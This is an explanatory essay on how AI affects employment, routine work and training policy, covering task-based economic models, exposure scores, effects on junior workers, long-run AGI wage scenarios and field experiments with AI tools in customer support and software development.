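# AI, unemployment and routine work, and the case for sharing AI's gains through retraining, upskilling and managerial training

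## How AI can remove, change or create work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as drafting a letter, answering a customer, writing a program or checking a contract for errors. Its use in ordinary workplaces spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Like earlier machines, AI can raise the amount a country produces from an hour of labour, but it can also leave some people worse off. Training is the usual answer to that second problem. When participants in a recent survey on the economics of AI assessed six possible policy responses, job retraining received the most support, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports.

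It is less clear whether training deserves that place. If AI makes a society richer but some of its workers poorer, training those workers might share the gains with them. It might also prepare them for jobs that do not exist or that AI takes next. To judge, we need to know how a machine that can do a task changes the demand for people, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Displacement, augmentation and unemployment

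Displacement happens when a machine takes over work that people did. A translator whose client switches to translation software has been displaced, even if she never appears in the unemployment figures. Augmentation is the use of AI to help a person do a task, as when a translator corrects a machine's first draft. In practice, the two overlap. A tool that augments one translator may well displace her colleague if correcting a draft takes half as long as translating from scratch.

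The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who don't have a job. Anyone who stops looking is no longer counted. Economists classify unemployment by its cause. It is frictional when people are between jobs because finding a vacancy takes time, and cyclical when a recession has cut spending and employers across the economy hire less. It is technological when machines have taken over people's work and those people cannot readily move to the work that remains. The cause matters because training can fix a shortage of skills but not a shortage of vacancies. The cause is also hard to establish in practice. For example, a firm may lay off a clerk in a recession and then buy software instead of rehiring when the recession ends.

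Retraining, unlike upskilling and managerial training, is aimed mainly at people who have lost their jobs. It prepares them for a different occupation. For example, a bookkeeper might learn to be a nursing assistant. Upskilling teaches new skills to people who stay in the same job or line of work, so a bookkeeper might learn to check accounts that software has prepared. Managerial training teaches people to plan, supervise and reorganise work, including the work that staff do with AI.

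### Routine work and the computer

Before language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it), the jobs most at risk from machines were routine ones. The standard definition comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. This has little to do with how dull or badly paid the task is. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine manual work, and keeping a ledger is routine cognitive work, which is common in clerical jobs. To explain why other tasks resist automation, the paper borrows a phrase from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell." Most adults can drive through city traffic and read handwriting on a cheque, but both counted as non-routine in 2003 because nobody could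 write down the rules.

Machines have been taking over repetitive physical work since the Industrial Revolution, but nineteenth-century technology created many clerical jobs. Computers reversed the growth in clerical work because they could store and act on information and became much cheaper. Over three decades, they took over much of the calculating and coordinating that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do. They also made some non-routine work more valuable, since managers make better decisions with timely market figures and lawyers write better briefs with a complete search of the case law.

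Autor and colleagues tested this account on US data for 1960 to 1998 by matching official job descriptions with surveys of who held each job. Routine work began to shrink in the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Those industries showed hardly any such shift in the 1960s, before most of them had computers, which is good evidence that computers contributed to it. The change in tasks could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that 60% came from tasks changing within occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed.

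Many of the routine jobs were in the middle of the skill and pay range. Deming (2015) describes a labour market that "hollowed out" from the 1990s as this middle shrank, a pattern economists call job polarisation. In the United States, according to a review from the research institute Brookings, middle-skill jobs lagged behind both low- and high-skill jobs in the 1990s and 2000s, but the pattern changed between 2016 and 2022, when high-skill jobs pulled ahead of all others.

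Earlier computers could not do non-routine work because somebody had to spell out the rules. Language models learn from examples instead, and Ide (2025) starts his argument in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* from this difference. A model that has processed a great many contracts can draft one, though no programmer ever specified what a good contract is. Autor and colleagues knew about software that learns patterns, but in 2003 they left it to a footnote because it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. Such software now writes, codes and analyses data. Exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, is therefore often high in professional jobs that earlier computers mostly helped, while routine clerical work is no safer than before.

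### The task model

The number of jobs depends on more than which tasks machines can do. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain how automation affects employment by treating production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts, and selling and delivering the shirt. Each task is done by either labour or capital, which here means machines and software.

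Now line the tasks up from those where people have the least advantage to those where they have the most, and mark a point I on the line. Below I machines do the work; above it only people can. The line ends at N. Automation moves I upwards. The invention of new tasks for people moves N upwards. The effect on workers runs through a simple identity:

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added

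Automation affects both labour's share of output and output itself. When a machine takes over a task, labour's share falls. This is the displacement effect. But firms automate the task because the machine is cheaper, so costs fall and output grows, which raises demand for people in all the tasks that machines still cannot do. This is the productivity effect. Labour gets a smaller share of a larger output, and whether the total amount it receives rises depends on how much money the machine saves.

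The model implies that mediocre machines are more worrying than brilliant ones. A machine that cuts costs sharply displaces workers, but it also makes customers much richer, and they spend the savings. A machine that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces displaces just as many people, with almost none of that benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines of the second kind "so-so technologies", and their example is automated customer service.

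New tasks keep appearing as automation takes over old ones, so people have not been confined to an ever smaller set of tasks over the past two centuries. These new tasks raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect). About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. Spending can also move towards industries that use more labour. Both happened when American farming mechanised. Labour's share of farm value added fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread. Yet demand for labour in the whole economy rose, because activity moved into industry, which relied much more on labour, and because labour's share within industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

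New tasks for workers do not always appear as fast as automation removes old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement cut US labour demand by 0.48% a year while reinstatement added back 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in the wage bill per head dropped from 2.5% a year to 1.33%. These figures are uncertain because Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe tasks directly. They inferred automation wherever labour's share of an industry fell by more than wages and capital costs would predict. They also assumed competitive markets, so an industry in which a few firms raised their profit margins would look as if it had automated.

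### Why the national unemployment rate may not move

Suppose an occupation employs 1% of the labour force and AI removes a fifth of its jobs. Even if all those workers kept looking for work and none found any, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points, which an ordinary swing in the business cycle could hide. Some of them will find other work, partly because customers who now pay less for the occupation's product will spend the savings elsewhere. Employers may also shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. Nobody then loses a job, but some applicants never get one. This seems to have happened to young workers in the US payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*.

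People who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. By Wladawsky-Berger's account, they expected US unemployment to rise from 4% to 6% and stay there until 2050, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%. An ageing population explains part of that fall, but the loss of work is still much larger than the unemployment rate alone would suggest.

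The unemployment rate can stay steady even when workers suffer considerable hardship. Bessen (2019) concludes in *Automation and Jobs* that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers to make disruptive moves to new industries and learn new skills. If he is right, the case for retraining does not depend on mass unemployment.

### A worked example: the same tool, more jobs or fewer

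How many people have to move to other work depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI removes a share s of the labour needed for each unit of output. Suppose also that labour is the only cost, the AI is free, and prices fall by the same proportion as costs. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

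Labour per unit is now (1 − s) times its old level, and so is the price. At the lower price customers buy (1 − s)^(−e) times as much as before. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, which gives

employment = (1 − s)^(1 − e) times its old level.

Jobs increase if e is above 1 and disappear if it is below 1. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the same condition and uses it to explain why rising productivity first added manufacturing jobs and later removed them. Labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but employment still grew because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. In the twentieth century productivity kept rising, but employment fell. Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. While cloth was expensive, most people owned little of it, and every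 fall in price brought in new buyers and new uses such as curtains. Once everybody had clothes and curtains, lower prices hardly increased sales. He estimates that the elasticity for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 to 0.16 between 1860 and 1982, and for cars from 6.77 to 0.15 between 1910 and 2007.

With s = 0.3, a saving of 30% of the labour, the formula gives these results:

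| Price elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (cotton cloth in 1995) | +1% | −29% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |
| 2.13 (cotton cloth in 1810) | +114% | +50% |

The technology is the same in every row, so even an accurate list of what AI can do cannot by itself predict job losses. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much demand for legal advice or software would grow if prices fell steeply. Jobs in those markets depend mostly on whether demand responds as it did for cotton in 1810 or as it did in 1995.

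The assumptions are optimistic for workers. Labour is rarely the only cost. If it makes up half the cost, a 30% labour saving lowers the price by only 15%, and with e = 1.5 employment falls by about 11% instead of rising by 20% as in the simple formula. Firms also pay for AI and for people to check its output, which shrinks the price cut further. Prices fall in step with costs only where competition forces them to. A firm with no serious rivals can keep its price, sell the same amount with 30% less labour and give the saving to its owners, leaving a large gain that the market has not shared.

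The formula also measures only total employment, not who keeps the jobs, so "no change in employment" could mean that ten juniors were dismissed and ten engineers hired. It doesn't hold for very large savings either. With e above 1 and s close to 1, it predicts that employment grows without limit even as AI removes the last need for labour.

### Beginners and the knowledge that nobody writes down

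In theory, AI may harm junior workers more than senior workers in the same occupation, because the two groups rely on different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge consists of explicit rules and procedures that people can pass on in manuals, textbooks and databases. Tacit knowledge is what experts cannot fully articulate. In an investment bank, filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, but knowing which model to choose and noticing that a figure looks wrong come from years of working alongside skilled people. Beginners have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Language models learned from text, which is where codified knowledge is recorded, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace what juniors know and complement what seniors know.

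Firms hesitate to teach general skills because a rival can hire the trainee away after they have paid for the training. Beginners cannot easily borrow to pay for it themselves, since a bank can't repossess expertise. Traditionally, firms have recovered the cost from the work juniors do. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers the associate's training. AI does contract review well, so it could remove the work that pays for that training.

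In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model what happens to this bargain. AI raises the minimum knowledge a trainee needs, because a trainee who knows less than the AI has nothing to sell. It may also raise the output of a fully trained expert. The outcome depends on the ratio of the expert's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio exceeds Euler's number, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, the senior has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI can destroy the career path. Kim (2026), in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, illustrates the model with a law firm where associates start on harder work and finish training sooner, so the partners get fewer years of cheap labour from them.

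Ide shows that automating entry-level work can do harm even if no entry-level jobs disappear. In his model, each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. Suppose every working expert needs four novices. Then only the best quarter of experts can find enough novices to operate, and every novice learns from one of them. If AI takes over half of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only two, and the top quarter release half their novices, who go to work for experts in the next quarter down. Output rises and all the novices still have jobs, but half of them now learn from less skilled experts and will pass on less skill when they become teachers, so growth can slow permanently. However, if AI saves experts enough supervision time, the best of them can run more projects and take on as many novices as before, or more. Ide thinks the early evidence points towards displacement,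 but admits that almost nobody has tracked where the displaced juniors go.

The prediction that beginners suffer first also depends on what kind of AI firms use. Ide points to his work with Eduard Talamàs, in which AI that can work autonomously mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist a person mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. Novices benefit when an assistant gives them the right answer, but not when an agent does their job.

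This is a problem for training policy because courses can teach codified knowledge, which AI now supplies cheaply. Workers gain tacit knowledge by working beside an expert, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that experience.

### If AI could do nearly everything

In the models so far, people keep plenty of tasks. If AI advances further, jobs made of several tasks could last until it can do nearly all tasks, and then disappear quickly. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job stays human as long as AI cannot do at least one of its core tasks. If AI can do 90% of all tasks, and a job has ten core tasks drawn at random, there is still a 65% chance that a person holds it. At 99%, the chance is under 10%. Real jobs bundle similar tasks, so the random draw probably overstates how long people would keep, say, a purely clerical job.

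*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines take over more tasks, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform every task humans can. With a fixed stock of capital, wages rise at first because automation makes the economy more productive. They fall once people are no longer scarce relative to the tasks that need them, even if machines still can't do some tasks. Investment can hold off or reverse this fall by building enough capital to make labour scarce again. If AI eventually does everything, wages collapse, but if enough ever harder tasks remain to be automated, wages can rise forever. Society could also preserve demand for human labour by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for people, which the paper calls "nostalgic jobs".

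Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which does not. With AGI and ever more computing power, machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. A worker's labour is then worth as much as the computing power it saves. Wages stay above zero, and on average above their level before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

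Restrepo accepts the common view that comparative advantage may always leave humans something to do, but argues that this would not help much. If only humans did some essential job, their fixed numbers would hold back the whole economy, and automating that job too would become profitable. If only humans did some inessential job, their pay could not rise above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

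Labour's long-run share of income depends on whether some essential task will always need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can never do one essential physical task, labour can keep a constant positive share. The proof uses a production function that fixes the shares of physical and cognitive work, so much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives three outcomes from one model. Labour's share falls to zero under full automation, capital's share falls to zero if a set of tasks stays human permanently, and capital keeps about a third of income if human tasks dwindle but never run out. In all three cases explosive growth is decades away, because the least productive tasks limit production and people are slow at the tasks that remain.

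Economists also disagree about whether labour's share is the right thing to worry about. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise wages while reducing labour's share. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. These estimates are for wages in general and don't show that a particular worker, such as a typist, will benefit.

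Retraining is useful in most of these scenarios as long as there are tasks that machines do badly, because it can move people towards them. In Restrepo's scenario, a course can move a worker to the task that saves the most computing power, but it cannot raise her pay above the price of the machine that could do it instead, and nearly all the growth goes to the machines' owners.

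## Measures of which jobs are exposed to AI

Retraining can move people towards tasks that machines do badly only if someone knows which jobs involve those tasks. Economists estimate this with exposure scores, which range from 0 if AI can speed up none of an occupation's tasks to 1 if it can speed up all of them. International bodies such as the OECD and the IMF use such scores to describe which workers AI may affect, but the results depend heavily on a few debatable choices.

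### How researchers score an occupation

Most scores of exposure to AI start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It lists almost 19,000 tasks across 923 occupations. One task for acute care nurses, for example, is setting up mechanical ventilators. Researchers rate each task's exposure, then average the ratings for each occupation.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) provides the most widely used ratings. It rates each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called β, is the average over its tasks, with those O\*NET classes as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

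Take an invented accounts clerk with four tasks:

| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write payment reminders | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Enter invoices in the company's accounts | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer customers' questions about their bills | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sort paper post (supplemental) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | | 4 |

The clerk's score is 4/7, or 0.57. It would be 0.29 if the two tasks that need extra software didn't count, and 0.86 if they counted in full.

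The half weight matters just as much for the whole workforce. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count is 36.2 million when tasks that need extra software get half weight, as in the original ratings. It falls to 5.5 million if those tasks count for nothing and rises to 74.1 million if they count in full. Mouchel et al. argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet.

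The ratings are also uncertain. Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the tasks, and the two agreed on only about 66% of them. The human raters knew language models well but did not necessarily know the jobs. Barbers were rated as fairly exposed, presumably because their paperwork counted as much as cutting hair.

These ratings date from 2023. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, with the AI systems of 2026 in mind. Each model had to break a task into steps and rate it by the step that took up most of the time. After an adjustment to fit actual use of AI, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Retraining as a paralegal would have lowered a court reporter's exposure to AI under the old scores but raised it under the new ones.

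An earlier measure, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, is based on abilities instead of tasks. It links the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation to what AI systems can do, so an occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that AI also has. Eloundou and colleagues found that their own scores were mostly unrelated to Felten's once they had accounted for other measures of automation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, reports results for both measures because they differ in which technologies they cover.

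### Scores based on actual use

Many tasks that AI could speed up are still done without it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has never observed Claude doing it. Anthropic's Economic Index matches samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks and classifies the conversations as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over the task with little input, as in "translate this document", or only sends Claude's draft back for changes. In augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together.

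The split between automation and augmentation depends a lot on how people reach the model. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API, which lets a company's own software call Claude, as automation, against about half of use on the Claude.ai website. In February 2026, augmentation still made up 53% of conversations on the website, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that use can differ even within the same task. When people produced blog posts and articles, the median chat took 13 rounds of back and forth, while the median session in Claude Code, a tool that works more independently, contained a single human prompt.

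In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined this usage data with the 2023 Eloundou ratings in a measure called observed exposure. A task scores 0 if it is rated infeasible or rarely appears in work-related use of Claude. Otherwise it scores 1 if the use is fully automated, 0.5 if augmentative, and a value in between for a mixture. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

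Suppose our clerk spends 30% of her time on invoices, which Claude handles automatically, and 20% on reminders, which clerks write together with Claude. The data show no use of Claude for customers' questions or the post. Her observed exposure is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers reach 67%. Another 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have none. Actual use is still far below AI's rated potential. In computing and mathematical jobs, AI could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Still, use is spreading. Workers could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks in 36% of jobs early in 2025 and in 49% a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

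Massenkoff and McCrory present observed exposure as a measure of displacement risk. Their main evidence is that for every 10 points of exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects an occupation's job growth over ten years to be 0.6 percentage points lower. The Eloundou score alone is not related to the Bureau's forecasts in this way. But comparing exposure with these forecasts is a weak test, because it compares one forecast with another. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the Bureau's past forecasts did little better than extending existing trends.

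A more serious problem is that Claude's users are not typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) points out that computing and mathematical occupations employ 3.4% of US workers but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, while food preparation employs 8.8% of workers and produces 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt the score from each occupation's share of conversations, statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries ranked near the top. When they used shares of employment instead, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced them, and the link between the score and the Bureau's forecasts shrank by 45%.

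The correction has its own bias towards large occupations, which probably explains part of the cashiers' rise. Still, the choice between the two rankings would matter a great deal to a training programme. Yin and Ogut calculate that if a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund followed the ranking based on Claude's users, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the workforce ranking does not class as exposed.

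Observed exposure also carries over mistakes from the 2023 ratings. If GPT-4 wrongly judged a task infeasible, it still scores zero, no matter how often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks account for only about 3% of Claude use, so the effect may be small. But *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* is right that a score built this way is not independent evidence of how widely workers have adopted AI.

Another approach is to ask workers. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June 2026 report, respondents said AI could do more of their work than their occupation's observed exposure suggests. More than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents were regular users, and 30% worked in computing and mathematics, so other workers might well give lower figures.

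### Routine work and AI exposure

Before language models, economists often measured the risk from automation by routine task intensity (RTI). In the version that David Autor and David Dorn introduced in 2013,

RTI = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A),

where R is the amount of routine work in an occupation, M the amount of non-routine manual work, such as driving, and A the amount of abstract work, such as analysis and management. If a data entry clerk's job scores 8 for routine, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract work, its RTI is ln(8/2), or about 1.4. A programmer with 2, 1 and 8 gets −1.4. (These inputs are invented.)

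The new measures of AI exposure overlap with the older routine task intensity (RTI) measure in clerical work but not in factory work. After accounting for other measures of automation, Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure to language models rises with routine cognitive work and falls with routine manual work. Office clerks and data entry keyers therefore score high on both RTI and AI exposure. Assembly work is highly routine but has low exposure, because a language model cannot do physical tasks such as fitting a car door. Programmers and financial analysts do little routine work but have high AI exposure.

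Retraining that protects people from one kind of automation may expose them to another. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) judge the main US public training programme partly by whether participants moved into less routine work. They acknowledge that a move could count as a success on this measure and still increase the worker's exposure to AI. A data entry clerk who retrained as a programmer would be one example.

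### Who holds the exposed jobs

On most measures, workers in exposed jobs are better paid and better educated than other workers, which is unusual for a group that might need retraining. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure, using data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47% more on average and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female. In that group, 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. Exposure scores based on the Eloundou ratings are also higher for better-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues calculated an average score of 0.50 for the best-paid fifth of workers and 0.18 for the worst-paid fifth.

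These averages don't show that many low-paid women in clerical jobs are also exposed. *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* (Cerquitelli, 2026) finds that exposure in male-dominated occupations is concentrated among skilled, well-paid jobs, but in female-dominated occupations it is about as high in low-paid jobs as in well-paid ones. A receptionist and a financial analyst may have similar exposure scores, but the analyst probably has more savings to live on while looking for other work.

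Outside the United States, the most detailed source is the global index that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, published in May 2025. The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels, based on Polish labour data, surveys of workers and expert reviews. Párraga Pérez's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest level. Clerical jobs are the most exposed. Rich countries have more of them, so 34% of employment there has some exposure, against 11% in low-income countries, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. International Business Times' *AI Could Change The Job Market Forever* (2026) reports that in high-income countries nearly one in ten employed women work in the most exposed occupations, compared with 3.5% of men.

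In *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO says it expects AI to transform most of these jobs rather than replace them. That may be right, but an exposure index cannot establish it.

### Why exposure does not predict job losses

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 study is the best-known example of why exposure scores should not be read as forecasts. It estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Experts labeled the occupations they felt sure about, and a statistical model extended those labels to the rest. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, not how many jobs employers would automate, but many people read the figure as a prediction of job losses. Ten years later, more Americans had jobs than in 2013 and unemployment was below 4%. The study's risk scores are also a poor guide to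 exposure to language models. With other measures held constant, occupations with a higher Frey and Osborne risk tend to score slightly lower on the Eloundou measure.

Eloundou and colleagues' definition of exposure doesn't distinguish augmentation from displacement. If AI halves the time our clerk needs for payment reminders, her employer might have her chase twice as many late payers, give her other work, or employ fewer clerks. Her score is 0.57 in all three cases. The outcome depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, which O\*NET task lists don't include.

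The effect of exposure on a job also depends on which tasks AI leaves to the worker. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and has more time to understand what a client wants and to test a strategy. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment may not change until AI has reached every task in a job. They also cite work by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who find that average exposure reduces demand for labour, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. If these economists are right, two occupations with the same average score could fare very differently. An early version of the ILO index used the spread of exposure across an occupation's tasks to separate jobs that AI might automate from jobs that it might augment. This classification is still inferred from task descriptions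 rather than from what employers did.

The Economic Index records actual use, but it classifies conversations rather than jobs. A freelance translator who hands whole documents to Claude counts as automating, though she may be serving more clients than before. A translator who has lost her clients no longer appears in the data as a user. Yin and Ogut therefore think that usage data capture augmentation among people who still do the work better than they capture substitution across the workforce.

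Employers also change what a job involves, but O\*NET resurveys each occupation only about every five years. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million US job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025 by the tasks they described. Average exposure was lower from the third quarter of 2023 than before. Firms advertising different jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%. Measures that give each occupation a fixed score can't detect those changes in tasks.

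Employment so far hasn't followed exposure in any simple way. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, reports estimates comparing 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026. Among people with a high school education or less, a one-point rise in exposure was associated with 8.8% higher employment for men and 9.5% lower employment for women.

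## Experiments with workers who are given AI tools

Researchers can measure how AI tools affect workers, which exposure scores do not show, by comparing workers who are given a tool with workers who aren't. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the tool, so it is the likely cause of any later difference between the groups. Other studies use a staggered rollout, in which a firm introduces the tool to different workers at different times. Researchers then compare the change among workers who have it with the change among those who don't, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

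### Customer support

Customer support is among the best-studied cases and the closest to routine work, because staff answer many of the same questions every day. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, helping the owners of small US firms with payroll, passwords and similar problems in chats of about 40 minutes. The AI read each chat and suggested replies and technical documents. Workers could ignore its suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

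The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT. Everyone had to attend a three-hour session first, and only two people taught it, so members of the same team started using the tool at different times. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from a base of 1.97. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

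The gain went mostly to less skilled and newer workers. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. New recruits who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months. Recruits without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

The tool could help beginners because it had learned from the best workers. Its developers trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. After the rollout, weaker workers' wording became more like that of stronger workers. The tool saved the most time on problems that a worker had seldom met, shortening those chats by 15%, compared with 10% for the most familiar problems.

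The top performers supplied the examples used to train the tool but got little in return. Their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly, perhaps because sending an adequate suggestion is easier than writing a better reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers for the data that train such tools. The question is fair because part of the company's gain came from its best workers' past chats.

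*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In early 2024 the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. On average, access shortened chats by only 1.1% and raised customer ratings slightly. Customers returned with the same problem as often as before, probably because the assistant did not change the company rules that limited what workers could offer.

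The effects differed widely between workers. Ratings for the weakest fifth rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while ratings for the strongest fifth fell by 0.28 points and more of their customers came back with the same problem. The strongest workers used the assistant least, so blind reliance on it probably doesn't explain their decline. Ni and colleagues suspect that multitasking does. Using the assistant increased the time top workers spent in other customers' chats by an estimated 27%, though that estimate is imprecise, and they took longer to reply.

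### Supervising an AI agent

In both of these studies, the AI made suggestions and a person did the work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the best-known early experiments all tested tools of this kind. AI agents, by contrast, carry out multi-step tasks themselves, and the person's job becomes supervising them.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 support workers, 302 of whom supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests. Only about 6% of chats were simple enough for the agent to handle. Those chats became 17% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Ratings for all other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention.

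The results also depended on when the worker stepped in. When the monitoring software alerted a worker because a request was too hard for the agent, customers were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout. When it alerted a worker only once the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats handled by people. Workers who took over these chats wrote fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions, as if they had given up on the customer. When workers took over earlier, on their own judgement, ratings were 0.52 points lower. Knowing when to intervene therefore looks like a skill worth teaching, although the trial did not test whether a course could teach it.

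Alibaba paid workers for each standard chat, whether they or the AI agent resolved it. The workers therefore shared in the gains from the time saved, at least as long as the company did not change the rate per chat.

### Software developers

In three trials, Cui and colleagues gave an early coding assistant to some of the 4,867 developers taking part at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and another large company. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks on average. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

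METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI could slow experts down. In its 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster.

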